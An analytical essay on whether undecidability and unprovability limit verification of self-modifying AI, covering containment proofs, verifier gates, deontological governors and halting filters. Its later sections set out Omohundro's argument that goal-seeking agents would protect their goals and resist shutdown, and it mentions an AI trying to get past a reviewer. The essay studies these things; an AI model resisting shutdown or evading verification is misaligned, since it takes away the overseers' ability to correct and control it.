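# Do undecidability and unprovability limit every self-preserving superintelligent agent?

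## The question and the theorems behind it

Between 1931 and 1955, Kurt Gödel, Alan Turing, Henry Gordon Rice and Martin Löb proved theorems about what programs can work out about programs and what systems of axioms can prove about themselves. The theorems concern the foundations of mathematics and computation, but writers on AI safety have since used them to argue about whether anyone, including the AI itself, can establish in advance what an AI will do after it changes its own code.

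Suppose an AI system that runs a company's servers has written a patch to its own planning code. Before the patch is installed, the engineers who built the system want to know whether the new version will stay within the limits they set. If the system chooses its actions by how well they serve some goal, it also has a reason to check whether the new version will keep that goal, since a version that drops the goal is unlikely to achieve it. The engineers and the system both need to know what the new program will do.

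The case is only mildly futuristic. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes pipelines in which an AI agent proposes a change to itself, such as a code patch or a rewritten prompt, and an automated gate accepts or rejects it. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May 2026. It added that full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and develops its own successor without human help, had not arrived.

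Some critics think the engineers' question has no reliable answer. They argue that nobody can verify that a self-modifying AI is safe, because what the new version will do is a fact about a program's behaviour, and no algorithm can determine all such facts. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) goes furthest in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He holds that the expressive power that makes a system generally intelligent also makes it impossible to certify as safe, and that a system can keep a safety certificate only if it has stopped changing what it computes.

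A common reply is that this argument, if it works at all, applies to the AI too. The forum post *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much* concluded that an agent could not reliably analyse even its own source code. One reader answered that the theorem doesn't stop anyone from proving things about particular programs. Another objected that the reasoning "proves too much", because it would mean that nobody can show any property of any program.

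This exchange mixes up three claims. The first is that the theorems rule out verified safety. The second, the parity argument, is that any limit they put on verifying a safe successor applies equally to an AI trying to verify that its successor keeps its goals, so the objection doesn't apply only to AI that people build to be safe. The third and most ambitious is that the limits apply to all intelligence, not just to one way of designing an agent. One of these claims can be true when another is false. For instance, the parity argument would still hold if the theorems prevented neither the engineers nor the AI from verifying a successor.

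### Programs, successors and verifiers

The theorems rely on coding agents as numbers. A trained model together with the code that runs it is a file, which is a string of zeros and ones and can be read as a whole number. Moser and colleagues therefore identify an agent with a number *p* and write φ*p* for the function that program number *p* computes. The function may be undefined for some inputs, because the program may run forever on them. Because programs are coded as numbers, they can serve as inputs to other programs or to themselves.

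Gumbau Mezquita defines self-modification as a computable function Φ on program numbers. It takes the number *x* of the current program and returns Φ(*x*), the number of its successor, which is the program that exists after one step of change. Applying Φ again gives the successor's successor. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one step of self-modification as a loop in which the program recovers its own source text, simulates it for at most a fixed number of steps, scores the result, applies a modification and outputs the successor.

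"Successor" also covers a new agent that the first one builds to carry on its goals while leaving its own code unchanged. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) modelled self-modification this way, as an agent approving the construction of another agent very like itself. The checking is much the same whether the new program overwrites the old one or runs beside it, because in both cases someone has to judge the new program before it acts.

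A verifier is a procedure that always halts and outputs yes or no on whether a program, or a change to one, has a required property. It is sound if it never approves anything that lacks the property, and complete if it never rejects anything that has it. Moser and colleagues point out that either is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects every update is sound and one that accepts every update is complete. Only achieving both is hard, and the impossibility results concern verifiers that are both sound and complete.

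Gates used in practice usually have neither. At Anthropic, a Claude model automatically reviews proposed changes to the company's code. When Anthropic went back over the bugs that had caused earlier incidents on claude.ai, it found that this reviewer would have flagged about one in three of them. It would have missed the rest, so it is not sound, but a company can still have good reason to run it.

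### The halting theorem and Rice's theorem

Some programs halt and some run forever. The halting theorem is that no single program, given any program *p* and any input *x*, always halts and correctly outputs whether *p* halts on *x*.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose there were such a program, H. We could then write a program *q* that takes a program *p* as input and runs H on the pair (*p*, *p*) to find out whether *p* would halt if given its own code. If H outputs "halts", *q* enters an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", *q* stops. When *q* is given its own code, it halts exactly when H outputs "runs forever". H is therefore wrong about *q*, so no such program exists.

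Textbooks usually credit the proof that the halting problem is undecidable to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found that the word "halt" does not occur in that paper. Turing proved that related problems are undecidable, including whether a machine will ever print a given symbol, which is easy to convert into the halting problem. Stephen Kleene gave the familiar self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit.

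They also quote the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who reads the proof as a formal version of an old argument against perfect introspection: if you could determine what you were going to do ten seconds from now, you could then do something else. His reading is apt, and it explains why people cite the theorem when they discuss minds that examine themselves. But the contradiction needs a program that runs the predictor and then acts against the prediction, and most programs don't do that. Even *q*'s behavior can be worked out. If someone offers a halting checker H, an actual program that always halts, anyone can run it on the pair (*q*, *q*), read the output, and know that *q* will do the reverse. H is therefore wrong about this case, though a different checker could answer it correctly.

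Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, extends the undecidability of halting to every non-trivial behavioural property of programs. A property is behavioural if it depends only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written. If two programs give the same outputs on the same inputs, and fail to halt on the same inputs, then either both have the property or neither does. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and some lack it. For any property that meets both conditions, no algorithm correctly decides, for every program, whether the program has it.

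The intuition is that one can hide a halting question inside any such property. Take a program that has the property, and put in front of it some unrelated computation that may or may not finish. If the computation finishes, the whole thing behaves like the original program. If it never finishes, the whole thing computes nothing at all. A checker that could always tell those two outcomes apart would also settle whether the computation halts. (Where computing nothing also counts as having the property, start from a program that lacks it.)

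The theorem needs all of its hypotheses, and loose statements of it tend to omit one. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses results of this kind to argue that no procedure can guarantee containment. It states Rice's theorem for any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. This is false without the word "behavioural". Whether a machine's description has at most 100 states is a non-trivial question, but anyone can answer it by counting. Whether a program halts within a million steps is also decidable, by running it for a million steps. Two programs can compute the same function at very different speeds, so a property that depends on running time is not behavioural in Rice's sense.

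The other hypothesis that is often overlooked is that the decision procedure must work for every program. Someone can avoid the theorem by accepting only programs written in a restricted form. A commenter on *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* gave the example of Coq, a language for writing machine-checked proofs, whose type system admits only programs that halt. It also rejects some programs that would have halted, so the check is sound but not complete.

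Moser and colleagues observe that "better than the current version" is a non-trivial behavioural property of a candidate program if some possible programs beat the current one and others do not. This assumes a fixed current system and a fixed standard of improvement that depends only on what programs compute. Rice's theorem then implies that no verifier is both sound and complete for this property across all candidates. It may still be easy to find out whether the particular patch on the servers is an improvement.

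### Gödel's theorems and Löb's theorem

The halting theorem and Rice's theorem concern algorithms, while Gödel's and Löb's theorems concern proofs in formal systems. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough that a program can check whether a statement is an axiom and whether a sequence of statements is a valid proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if it proves only truths. Logicians call it complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation.

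Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the version J. Barkley Rosser proved in 1936, states that for any consistent formal system F containing a modest amount of arithmetic, there is a statement in F's language that F neither proves nor disproves. Robinson arithmetic, which has seven axioms for counting, addition and multiplication, is sufficient, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*. The theorem also applies to Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, which adds the principle of induction, and to the set theory ZFC, which is strong enough for all ordinary mathematics. It does not apply to the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, or to Alfred Tarski's theory of the real numbers, both of which are complete.

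Gödel coded statements and proofs as numbers so that arithmetic could express facts about what F proves. Prov(A) is the arithmetical statement that F proves A. Gödel constructed a sentence G for which F proves the equivalence "G if and only if not Prov(G)". If F proved G, it would also prove Prov(G), since F can confirm that a particular finite proof exists. By the equivalence, F would then also prove the negation of G, and so be inconsistent. If F is consistent, it therefore does not prove G, and G is true because it is equivalent to the statement that F does not prove it.

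The theorem concerns proof in one particular system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore calls it a misunderstanding to conclude, as people often do, that some truths cannot be proved in any system. Adding G to F as a new axiom gives a larger system that proves G in one line. That system has its own Gödel sentence, which it cannot prove, and the same is true after each further addition of this kind.

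Incompleteness also follows from the halting theorem, and this argument bears more directly on software. If a sound F could settle, for every program and input, whether the program halts, then searching through F's proofs one by one would always give the right answer. The halting theorem rules out any such procedure. When a program does halt, F can prove it with a record of the run, so the cases F cannot settle are programs that run forever but cannot be proved in F to do so. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a system may be safe even though the framework its verifiers use cannot prove it.

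The second incompleteness theorem says that if F is consistent and contains slightly more arithmetic than the first theorem needs, then F does not prove its own consistency. F can reproduce the first half of the argument about G, so it proves that if F is consistent, then G holds. If F also proved its own consistency, it would therefore prove G, which that argument rules out for a consistent F. The theorem assumes that "F is consistent" is expressed in the normal way, as the statement that F does not prove 0 = 1. With an artificial definition of provability that Rosser devised, a system can prove a sentence that looks like a statement of its own consistency.

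The theorem rules out a system's proof of its own consistency, which is perhaps a smaller loss than it seems. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own consistency, so such a proof would have been poor evidence anyway. The theorem also does not rule out a proof in another system. Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic in 1936, using a form of induction that cannot be justified within Peano arithmetic.

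Löb's theorem, from 1955, makes the exclusion exact. One would like F to endorse its own proofs by proving, for every statement A, the implication Prov(A) → A: "if F proves A, then A is true". Löb showed that F proves this implication only for those statements A that F proves anyway. The theorem needs F's provability predicate to meet three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* sets out:

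- If F proves A, then F proves Prov(A).
- F proves that if Prov(A → B) and Prov(A), then Prov(B).
- F proves that if Prov(A), then Prov(Prov(A)).

Peano arithmetic meets all three conditions, and so does any normal formalisation of a stronger theory. Substituting 0 = 1 for A gives the second incompleteness theorem, because "if F proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that F is consistent. Arbital's *Löb's theorem* describes the result as "a problem of self-trust". We may be quite sure that whatever Peano arithmetic proves about whole numbers is true, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove this in general. It can prove "if A is provable, then A" only for statements A that it already proves. The same limitation leads to what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named the Löbian obstacle, in which an agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that an agent using the same axioms reasons soundly.

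### Undecidable, unprovable, intractable

Much of the disagreement over AI comes from confusing different ways in which a question can be hard to answer. A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable when no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. For example, the equation *x*² + *y*² = 2 has four integer solutions, and *x*² + *y*² = 3 has none, but no algorithm can determine for every polynomial equation whether it has an integer solution. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof of this in 1970, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. Each equation either has a solution or doesn't, and for a great many it is easy to tell which. It is therefore a mistake to call a single patch undecidable, since it is not a class of questions. The general problem of judging patches may be undecidable, but a developer can narrow that problem by refusing patches that are hard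 to judge.

A statement is unprovable in a formal system if the system has no proof of it, even if it is true. Logicians sometimes also call a statement "undecidable" when a system neither proves nor disproves it, which has caused much of the confusion. Goodstein's theorem is a clear example of unprovability. A Goodstein sequence starts with a whole number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. The first step changes every 2 to a 3 and subtracts 1, the next changes every 3 to a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. From 3 the sequence runs 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. From 4 it runs 4, 26, 41, 60 and climbs for an immensely long time before it comes down. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic can prove this for any one starting number but cannot prove the general theorem. Set theory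 can. The remedy for unprovability is a stronger system, if there are grounds to believe its axioms, and a safety claim that one set of axioms leaves open may be routine to prove in another.

An algorithm could in principle answer an intractable question, but it would need more computation than anyone can carry out. Gumbau Mezquita's example is chess, which has a finite number of positions, about 10⁴⁴. A program could therefore work backwards from the finished games and establish the best result either side can force, but no computer could get through all the positions. This limit doesn't involve undecidability or unprovability. A clever shortcut or much more hardware would help, whereas no hardware helps with an undecidable class of questions.

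Intractability is less famous than undecidability and unprovability, but it is an important limit on real machines. The halting theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no physical computer has. A closed machine with fixed memory has finitely many states, so it must eventually either halt or repeat a state, and if it repeats one, it will loop forever. Whether such a machine halts is therefore decidable. But one kilobyte of memory allows 2⁸¹⁹² states, a number with more than two thousand digits, so an exhaustive check is infeasible even for machines far smaller than a modern AI system.

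## The claim that no one can verify a superintelligence

The best-known argument from the halting theorem to AI safety comes from Alfonseca and colleagues, whose paper circulated from 2016 and appeared in a journal in January 2021. They conclude that nobody can be certain of containing a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than the best human minds), because no algorithm can determine in advance whether it would harm people. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem*, arguing from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably.

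### The reduction from halting

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that experts can test the superintelligence in a perfect box, where it can't hurt anyone, and that someone can write a perfectly reliable control strategy in a programming language. Under these assumptions, the engineers only have to decide when to let the machine act.

In the model, the machine runs a program R on an input D, which describes the state of the world. A function Harm(R, D) returns "true" if running R on D would harm people and "false" if it would not. Another function, Control(R, D), blocks the run if Harm returns "true" and allows it otherwise. Containment therefore requires Harm to always halt with the right answer.

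To show that no such function exists, they describe a program called HaltHarm. It takes a Turing machine T and an input I, runs T on I, and then calls HarmHumans, a routine that harms people and finishes in finite time. Running T can't hurt anyone, because T has no contact with the outside world, so HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I. A working Harm function, given HaltHarm as the program and the pair (T, I) as the input, would therefore determine whether T halts on I. The halting theorem rules out any procedure that does this for every pair, so the Harm function can't exist.

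The proof is correct, but nobody would want to build HaltHarm. To extend the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program it receives as data; that the possible states of the world include every input such a machine can run; and that R's programming language contains at least one operation that harms people. They think a superintelligence and its surroundings would be complex enough to meet all three conditions.

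The assumption is only about what R could run, which is too weak to support the conclusion. A web browser can run any program written in JavaScript, and the language its developers used has commands for deleting files. It doesn't follow that the browser deletes files whenever a script finishes. For the proof to apply to a superintelligence, the machine would have to obey the instruction "run T on I, then harm people" for any T and I that it came across. We would already know that such a machine was dangerous, because anyone could make it harm people by picking a T that halts at once.

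Both sides tend to overlook that the proof keeps the program fixed, as HaltHarm, and varies only the input. Undecidability can therefore arise even for a single program, if the question is whether it does harm on input D, for every possible D. But it can arise only for a program that does harm on some inputs. If R is harmless on every input, a procedure that always outputs "false" is right about R every time, even if nobody knows that it is. Before letting the machine out, the engineers want to know whether R is harmless on all the inputs it might receive, and HaltHarm plainly is not.

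Alfonseca and colleagues also state that any solution to the harm problem must simulate R running on D. This claim is false, and the proof doesn't use it. A checker can read a program's code, find no harmful instructions, and approve the program without running it.

### Programs that engineers choose

The main objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, February 2021) is that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers choose theirs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff made a similar point in a 2013 footnote about Rice's theorem, which limits what one can decide about programs in general but leaves designers free to choose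 programs they can reason about.

In *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, Jilk (2016) used Rice's theorem to show that no general procedure can verify that an agent always follows a given set of rules. He added that the result does not rule out a manual proof for one particular agent. He thought such proofs would be laborious, because developers would have to redo them after every change to the code, and a proof about a system that learns would have to cover everything it might learn from.

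An example in Alfonseca and colleagues' own paper now supports CSER. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that, among all machines with the same number of states, writes the most symbols on a blank tape before halting. No algorithm can recognise busy beavers of every size. To show how hard the problem is even for tiny machines, the paper mentioned about 40 five-state machines that nobody had proved to run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a proof checked in Coq, although the general problem remains undecidable.

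Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection about chosen programs. They agree that formal verification (proving that software meets a specification) works for restricted classes of programs, such as train scheduling software. But they think such restrictions are useless for a superintelligence, which would be written in a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation) and would take the state of the world as its input. They argue that epidemics, poverty and climate change are too hard for a restricted system to solve.

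CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines. The problems we want solved aren't arbitrary, so a machine that solves them doesn't need to run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, yet we don't conclude that people are unpredictable in principle.

I think CSER is right about the logic. A programmer can still write a simple program in a Turing-complete language. The suggestion about subroutines is less convincing than it was in 2021, because AI agents now routinely write and run code. But an agent can run arbitrary code safely if something reliable stands between the code and the outside world. Jilk calls such a device a "deontological governor". It receives each action the agent proposes, together with the agent's history, and passes on only actions the rules permit. The engineers then have to prove the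 governor correct and show that the agent can't get around it, but they don't have to predict what the agent will compute.

A governor would solve even the problem that Alfonseca and colleagues pose. In their model, harm is an explicit, named operation. A governor that blocks HarmHumans whenever a program calls it would make HaltHarm harmless, without having to determine whether T halts. In the real world, containment is hard because no instruction is labeled "harm", not because of the halting theorem.

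A better objection to CSER's reply is that engineers choose only an AI's architecture, data and training method. Training then produces the program itself, as billions of numerical weights that no one wrote. The engineers can still reject the result, but that helps little if every network capable enough to be useful is also too complicated to verify. CSER concedes that real programs may be unpredictable in practice, and calls this "a great potential source of risk". The reply therefore shows that the halting theorem doesn't forbid a verified superintelligence, but not that anyone knows how to make one.

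CSER also asserts that writing a program whose behaviour is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, provides some evidence on this. He generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions for a simple machine with one forbidden operation. About 1.6% of the programs performed it. Watching each program for 8 steps missed up to 30.2% of these, depending on program length, but watching for 128 steps missed none. Hard cases seem to be rare among random programs. But these programs are tiny, and a random sample is a poor guide if the program under review comes from an AI that is trying to get past the reviewer.

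### A safe program that ZFC cannot prove safe

CSER's printing program is very easy to verify. It takes no input, has no loop, prints one line and stops, so a record of its run proves that it never does harm. Jilk's example, an agent that never acts, is even easier to verify.

Now consider a program Z that goes through all possible proofs in the set theory ZFC, one after another, and does harm if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, there is no such proof, and Z searches forever without doing harm. If ZFC is inconsistent, Z eventually finds one and does harm. Z is therefore safe if and only if ZFC is consistent.

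ZFC can prove this equivalence, which depends only on what Z's code does. If ZFC could also prove that Z is safe, it could prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out unless ZFC is inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, Z is safe but ZFC cannot prove it.

CSER's reply therefore needs qualifying, because picking one particular program doesn't ensure that the verifier's system contains a proof of its safety. The obstacle with Z is unprovability rather than undecidability, since the question of whether Z is safe has a single answer, "safe", which a procedure could simply output. If we add to ZFC the axiom that ZFC is consistent, the resulting stronger system can prove in a few lines that Z is safe. But anyone who doubts that Z is safe has the same reason to doubt the new axiom.

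Pérez-Acle gives a similar example from more familiar mathematics. The program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem in November 2026. He ran the program for up to a million steps, and it never performed the forbidden operation. A control program, built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, performed it at step 1,001. Unlike Z, the Goldbach program might be provably safe in ZFC, although nobody has found a proof.

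He also shows how to build, for any sound verifier, a safe program that the verifier can't approve. The program searches for evidence that the verifier would accept as proof of the program's safety, and does harm if it finds any. A sound verifier can't accept any such evidence, because the program would then find it and do harm. The program therefore searches forever and does no harm. Its code is the verifier's code plus a wrapper of nearly constant length, which was 938 to 949 characters for four simple verifiers of 64 to 409 characters.

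These examples don't worry me much as they stand. Each program contains a harmful instruction that runs only if a certain condition is met, and if the program is safe, that condition is never met. The engineers can delete the instruction. If Z is safe, the deletion doesn't change what Z does, and anyone can see that the edited program is harmless. This works whenever "safe" means "never performs this operation" and the operation is easy to recognise. For rules of that kind, a developer who insists on a proof has to reject some programs but can still get every safe behaviour from programs that can be proved safe.

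The trick fails for duties, such as a rule that the program must eventually answer every request, because there is no instruction to delete. Checking arbitrary programs is also harder for duties than for prohibitions. A procedure can confirm every violation of a prohibition by watching the program for long enough, though it can't confirm every case of compliance. Pérez-Acle proves that for the duty to answer, no procedure can confirm all the programs that comply, and none can confirm all those that don't. A program that has answered a thousand requests may ignore the next one, and a program that hasn't answered yet may only be slow. He recommends writing requirements so that a visible action, such as publishing a signed statement before the program acts, establishes compliance.

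### One program in an open-ended world

In a 2026 forum discussion, a commenter granted that engineers care only about the systems they build, but argued that they would still have to prove a universal claim. To show that one agent is safe, they must show that it behaves well in every state of the world that could matter. On this view, restricting the range of programs just moves the problem to the range of situations.

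But a universal claim can have a short proof. For example, we can prove that twice any whole number is even without checking each number. Suppose that every command from the AI that runs the company's servers has to pass through a routine that discards any command to delete a backup. Then no such command gets through, whatever the AI has read, inferred or been told. The proof has to cover only the routine and the absence of any other path to the backups, not every situation the AI might encounter.

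The rejoinder is right that narrowing the question to one program doesn't guarantee a proof. "Z never does harm" is also a universal claim, about every step of an endless search, and ZFC can't prove it. But that is no reason to expect the same problem in a program that engineers have designed to be easy to check. The halting theorem still doesn't apply when an agent can face unlimited situations, because whether this one agent always keeps to the rule is a single question.

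The reply is stronger if "safe" refers to what happens in the world. Jilk distinguishes an agent's actions from their outcomes. A rule about actions defines which outputs are acceptable given everything the agent has perceived and done so far, and one can hope to prove that an agent follows such a rule. Outcomes also depend on how the world responds, and Jilk thinks trying to validate them is futile because neither we nor the agent can predict consequences accurately enough.

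Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, gives a good example. An AI helps a drug company optimise how two proteins bind, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. Later a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same work becomes dangerous. No proof about the AI's code could have revealed this. This seriously limits what verification can guarantee, but the limit comes from our ignorance of the world and would remain even if the halting problem were decidable.

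### Finite machines

A physical computer has finite memory, so exhaustive checking can in principle determine what it will do. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) rely on this kind of finiteness in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but propose that developers build AI systems whose alignment follows from how they are constructed.

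The proposal starts with a judge, a function that takes an input and the AI's output and returns whether the output is acceptable. Developers begin with a finite set of components that they have proved acceptable to the judge, and a finite set of ways to combine them that they have proved preserve this property. Every system they can assemble from these in finitely many steps is then acceptable too, so they don't have to verify each of the infinitely many possible systems separately.

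Melo and colleagues also require that the AI always halts. An ordinary feed-forward neural network does, because it performs a fixed number of arithmetic operations. If its input is L bits long, one could run it on all 2ᴸ possible inputs and show every output to the judge. Alignment is then decidable, but checking it this way is intractable for inputs of any realistic size. They therefore suggest a filter that runs the judge on each output as it is produced and replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless default. This works for any model that halts, if the judge is right about what is acceptable.

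Halting is harder to guarantee for an agent, because it calls a network in a loop that may never end, even though each call halts. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that stops the system after a fixed number of steps, or a final state that it can't leave. They also suggest an objective that penalizes the system more the longer it runs. This idea is weaker than the others because engineers would still have to prove that the AI acts on the incentive to stop.

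They write that once halting is decidable, other properties become decidable too, including alignment. This is true only if the inputs are bounded. A small change to one of Pérez-Acle's constructions gives a program that, on input *n*, runs some Turing machine T for *n* steps and misbehaves if T has halted by then. The program halts on every input, but it misbehaves on some input if and only if T eventually halts, and no algorithm can determine that for every T. If inputs have at most L bits, there are only finitely many cases to check. So the proposal needs bounded inputs as well as guaranteed halting, and the example of a network with an L-bit input has both.

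Melo and colleagues acknowledge that decidability "is not a solution for the alignment problem", since the answer to a decidable question may be "misaligned" and may take too long to compute. They would like developers to keep the number of states that need checking to about 2⁸⁰, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ for a machine with a megabit of memory.

Gumbau Mezquita rejects this way out. He relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 about finite structures, which are finite collections of objects with relations between them. A halting run of a Turing machine fits into a finite table that records which symbol is in each cell at each step. So for any machine M, one can write a logical sentence that is true in some finite structure if and only if M halts. Its negation is true in all finite structures if and only if M runs forever. No algorithm can therefore decide which sentences are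 true in all finite structures, or even list them all. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no general method can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations.

He concedes that safety is decidable for any one fixed finite structure, by exhaustive search, but he argues that this can be intractable. For the kind of specification that he thinks a self-improving AI requires, the problem is PSPACE-hard in the worst case. This means that it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Most computer scientists expect that some of those problems have no polynomial-time solution. (He also states that, on this assumption, some specifications have no verification procedure faster than exponential. That doesn't follow, because there are growth rates between polynomial and exponential.)

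If a system stays as it is, its safety surely requires a guarantee only for the configuration that the engineers have built, not for all finite configurations. A company that has built one machine doesn't need a method for certifying every machine that anyone could build. A well-chosen design may even allow a guarantee that covers every size. Programmers, for example, prove by induction that a sorting routine works on lists of any length. Trakhtenbrot's theorem allows such proofs because it rules out only a method that works for every sentence, so the same reply applies to it as to Rice's theorem.

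Intractability is harder to dismiss, and Pérez-Acle has the most direct result. To find out whether a program will do something forbidden within its first T steps, engineers can run it for T steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. A checker that reads the code instead can't always answer much sooner, because someone can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. If the checker answers well before step T, it is wrong about this program. A checker that is right about every program must therefore run for roughly T steps on this one.

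Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers against programs of this kind, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full time was always right, and each of the seven faster ones was wrong about its own adversary at every limit. For programs with *m* bits of memory, the same argument shows that an infallible checker needs about *m* bits of memory and, in the worst case, on the order of 2ᵐ steps. Melo and colleagues had worried that checking a finite computer would require a much larger one, which would in turn require an even larger one to check it. Pérez-Acle's bound is less demanding, and it applies only to a checker that must be right about all programs of a given size. A small checker can be right about a very large program if the program is simple in the relevant respect.

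Großmann also cites proofs about the kinds of system that developers actually train. Verifying simple properties is NP-complete for a common type of neural network, and EXPSPACE-complete for an idealised version of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Every known method for the first problem takes exponential time in the worst case, and the second provably requires exponential memory in the worst case. Großmann notes that these worst-case results do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify, although his title suggests a more sweeping conclusion.

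A verifier can avoid the worst cases by rejecting every program it cannot prove safe. Linux does this for eBPF programs, which are small extensions that run inside the operating system's core. Some safe extensions are rejected as a result. The method works partly because programmers write their extensions to pass the check. Developers of a large neural network have much less control over how easy it will be to check, and no theorem settles whether a network can be both highly capable and easy to verify.

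Gumbau Mezquita wants a guarantee over all configurations because an AI that modifies itself might turn into any of them, so a guarantee for the current machine might not hold after its next change. That is a fair reason to check each change before the machine makes it, but it would justify the wider guarantee only if the machine were free to make any change.

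## What an agent must check to preserve itself

A machine that acts to achieve a goal has its own reason to be selective about changes to itself. Suppose an AI runs a factory and takes whatever actions it expects to yield the most paperclips. A supplier offers it a new planner, the component that compares possible courses of action, which does in a minute what the old one does in an hour. Before installing it, the AI would have reason to check whether it will survive the change. "Survive" can mean at least three things here, and each needs a different check.

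The most obvious thing an AI must check before replacing its planner is whether it will still be running afterwards. The new planner might freeze on an unusual order, or draw so much power that the owner shuts the factory. The AI therefore has to check the new program together with the building, the power grid and the people nearby. The result has to hold for as long as there is work to do, which is forever for a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible.

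Goal preservation requires that whatever runs afterwards still pursues paperclips. A planner that counted staples as paperclips would keep the factory busy but fail this test. The check covers what the new program would choose in every situation it might meet, so Rice's theorem bears on the general form of the question. The check also extends to programs that don't exist yet, because the new version will get offers of its own. If the AI builds a second controller with the same goal and the owner then scraps the first, the goal outlasts the original machine.

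An agent can also keep its goal but start to reason badly. Its standards of reasoning are the rules by which it weighs evidence, accepts proofs, decides when to experiment and approves later upgrades. Suppose the new planner is fast because it never tries out unfamiliar steel suppliers. The AI would still want paperclips, but it might buy from the wrong firm for years. So it also has to check how the new program forms and revises its beliefs. A mistake would last, since a lax rule for approving upgrades applies to every later upgrade. A sensible agent would still replace bad standards with better ones, but it has to establish, using only its present standards, that the new ones are no worse.

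### Omohundro's argument

The parity argument matters only if capable agents do try to preserve themselves. If they didn't, a limit on checking successors would be a problem for the engineers alone. The usual reason for thinking that they do comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is. Changing its own code is one such action, and an unusually weighty one, because it affects everything the system does later. A faster algorithm pays off forever. A change that subtly alters the goal does lasting damage, as judged by the present goal. The system therefore has reason to study itself closely before it changes anything, and to protect its utility function, the rule that scores how good each outcome is. It has a similar reason to resist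 shutdown, since a machine that is off makes no paperclips. (His own example is a robot that plays chess.)

On this argument, continued operation is only a means to the goal. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) calls the utility function the "most precious part" of a system and expects systems to copy themselves or build proxy agents as insurance. Even so, a system would usually try to keep itself running, because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of any other agent's. He also describes agents that would accept a different goal under pressure. A system that had run out of money might take payment to promote a marketer's products, and one that had lost a war might give up some of its aims to avoid destruction.

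The earlier talk describes three stranger exceptions. A utility function might refer to its own stored value, so that changing the value is the best way to satisfy it. A utility function might also take up so much storage that it is worth deleting the parts the system expects never to use. And an agent might deter attackers by giving itself a real desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, an idea Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman. He therefore treats goal preservation as a strong tendency that has exceptions.

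He expects agents to change their standards of reasoning. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and pay for every ticket. An AI that can inspect its own code has an incentive to remove such flaws before anyone exploits them. So the paperclip maker would protect its goal while rewriting the reasoning it uses to pursue that goal. This combination makes checking necessary, because an agent that wanted nothing to change could leave its code alone.

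### A formal model of the drive for resources

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) tried to support Omohundro's argument with mathematics. They model a universe with finitely many regions, each in one of finitely many states. At each step the agent chooses an action for every region. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there, and actions can consume resources or produce more. Each region's final state has a score, and the agent's utility is the sum of these scores. The agent always follows a plan that maximizes this utility.

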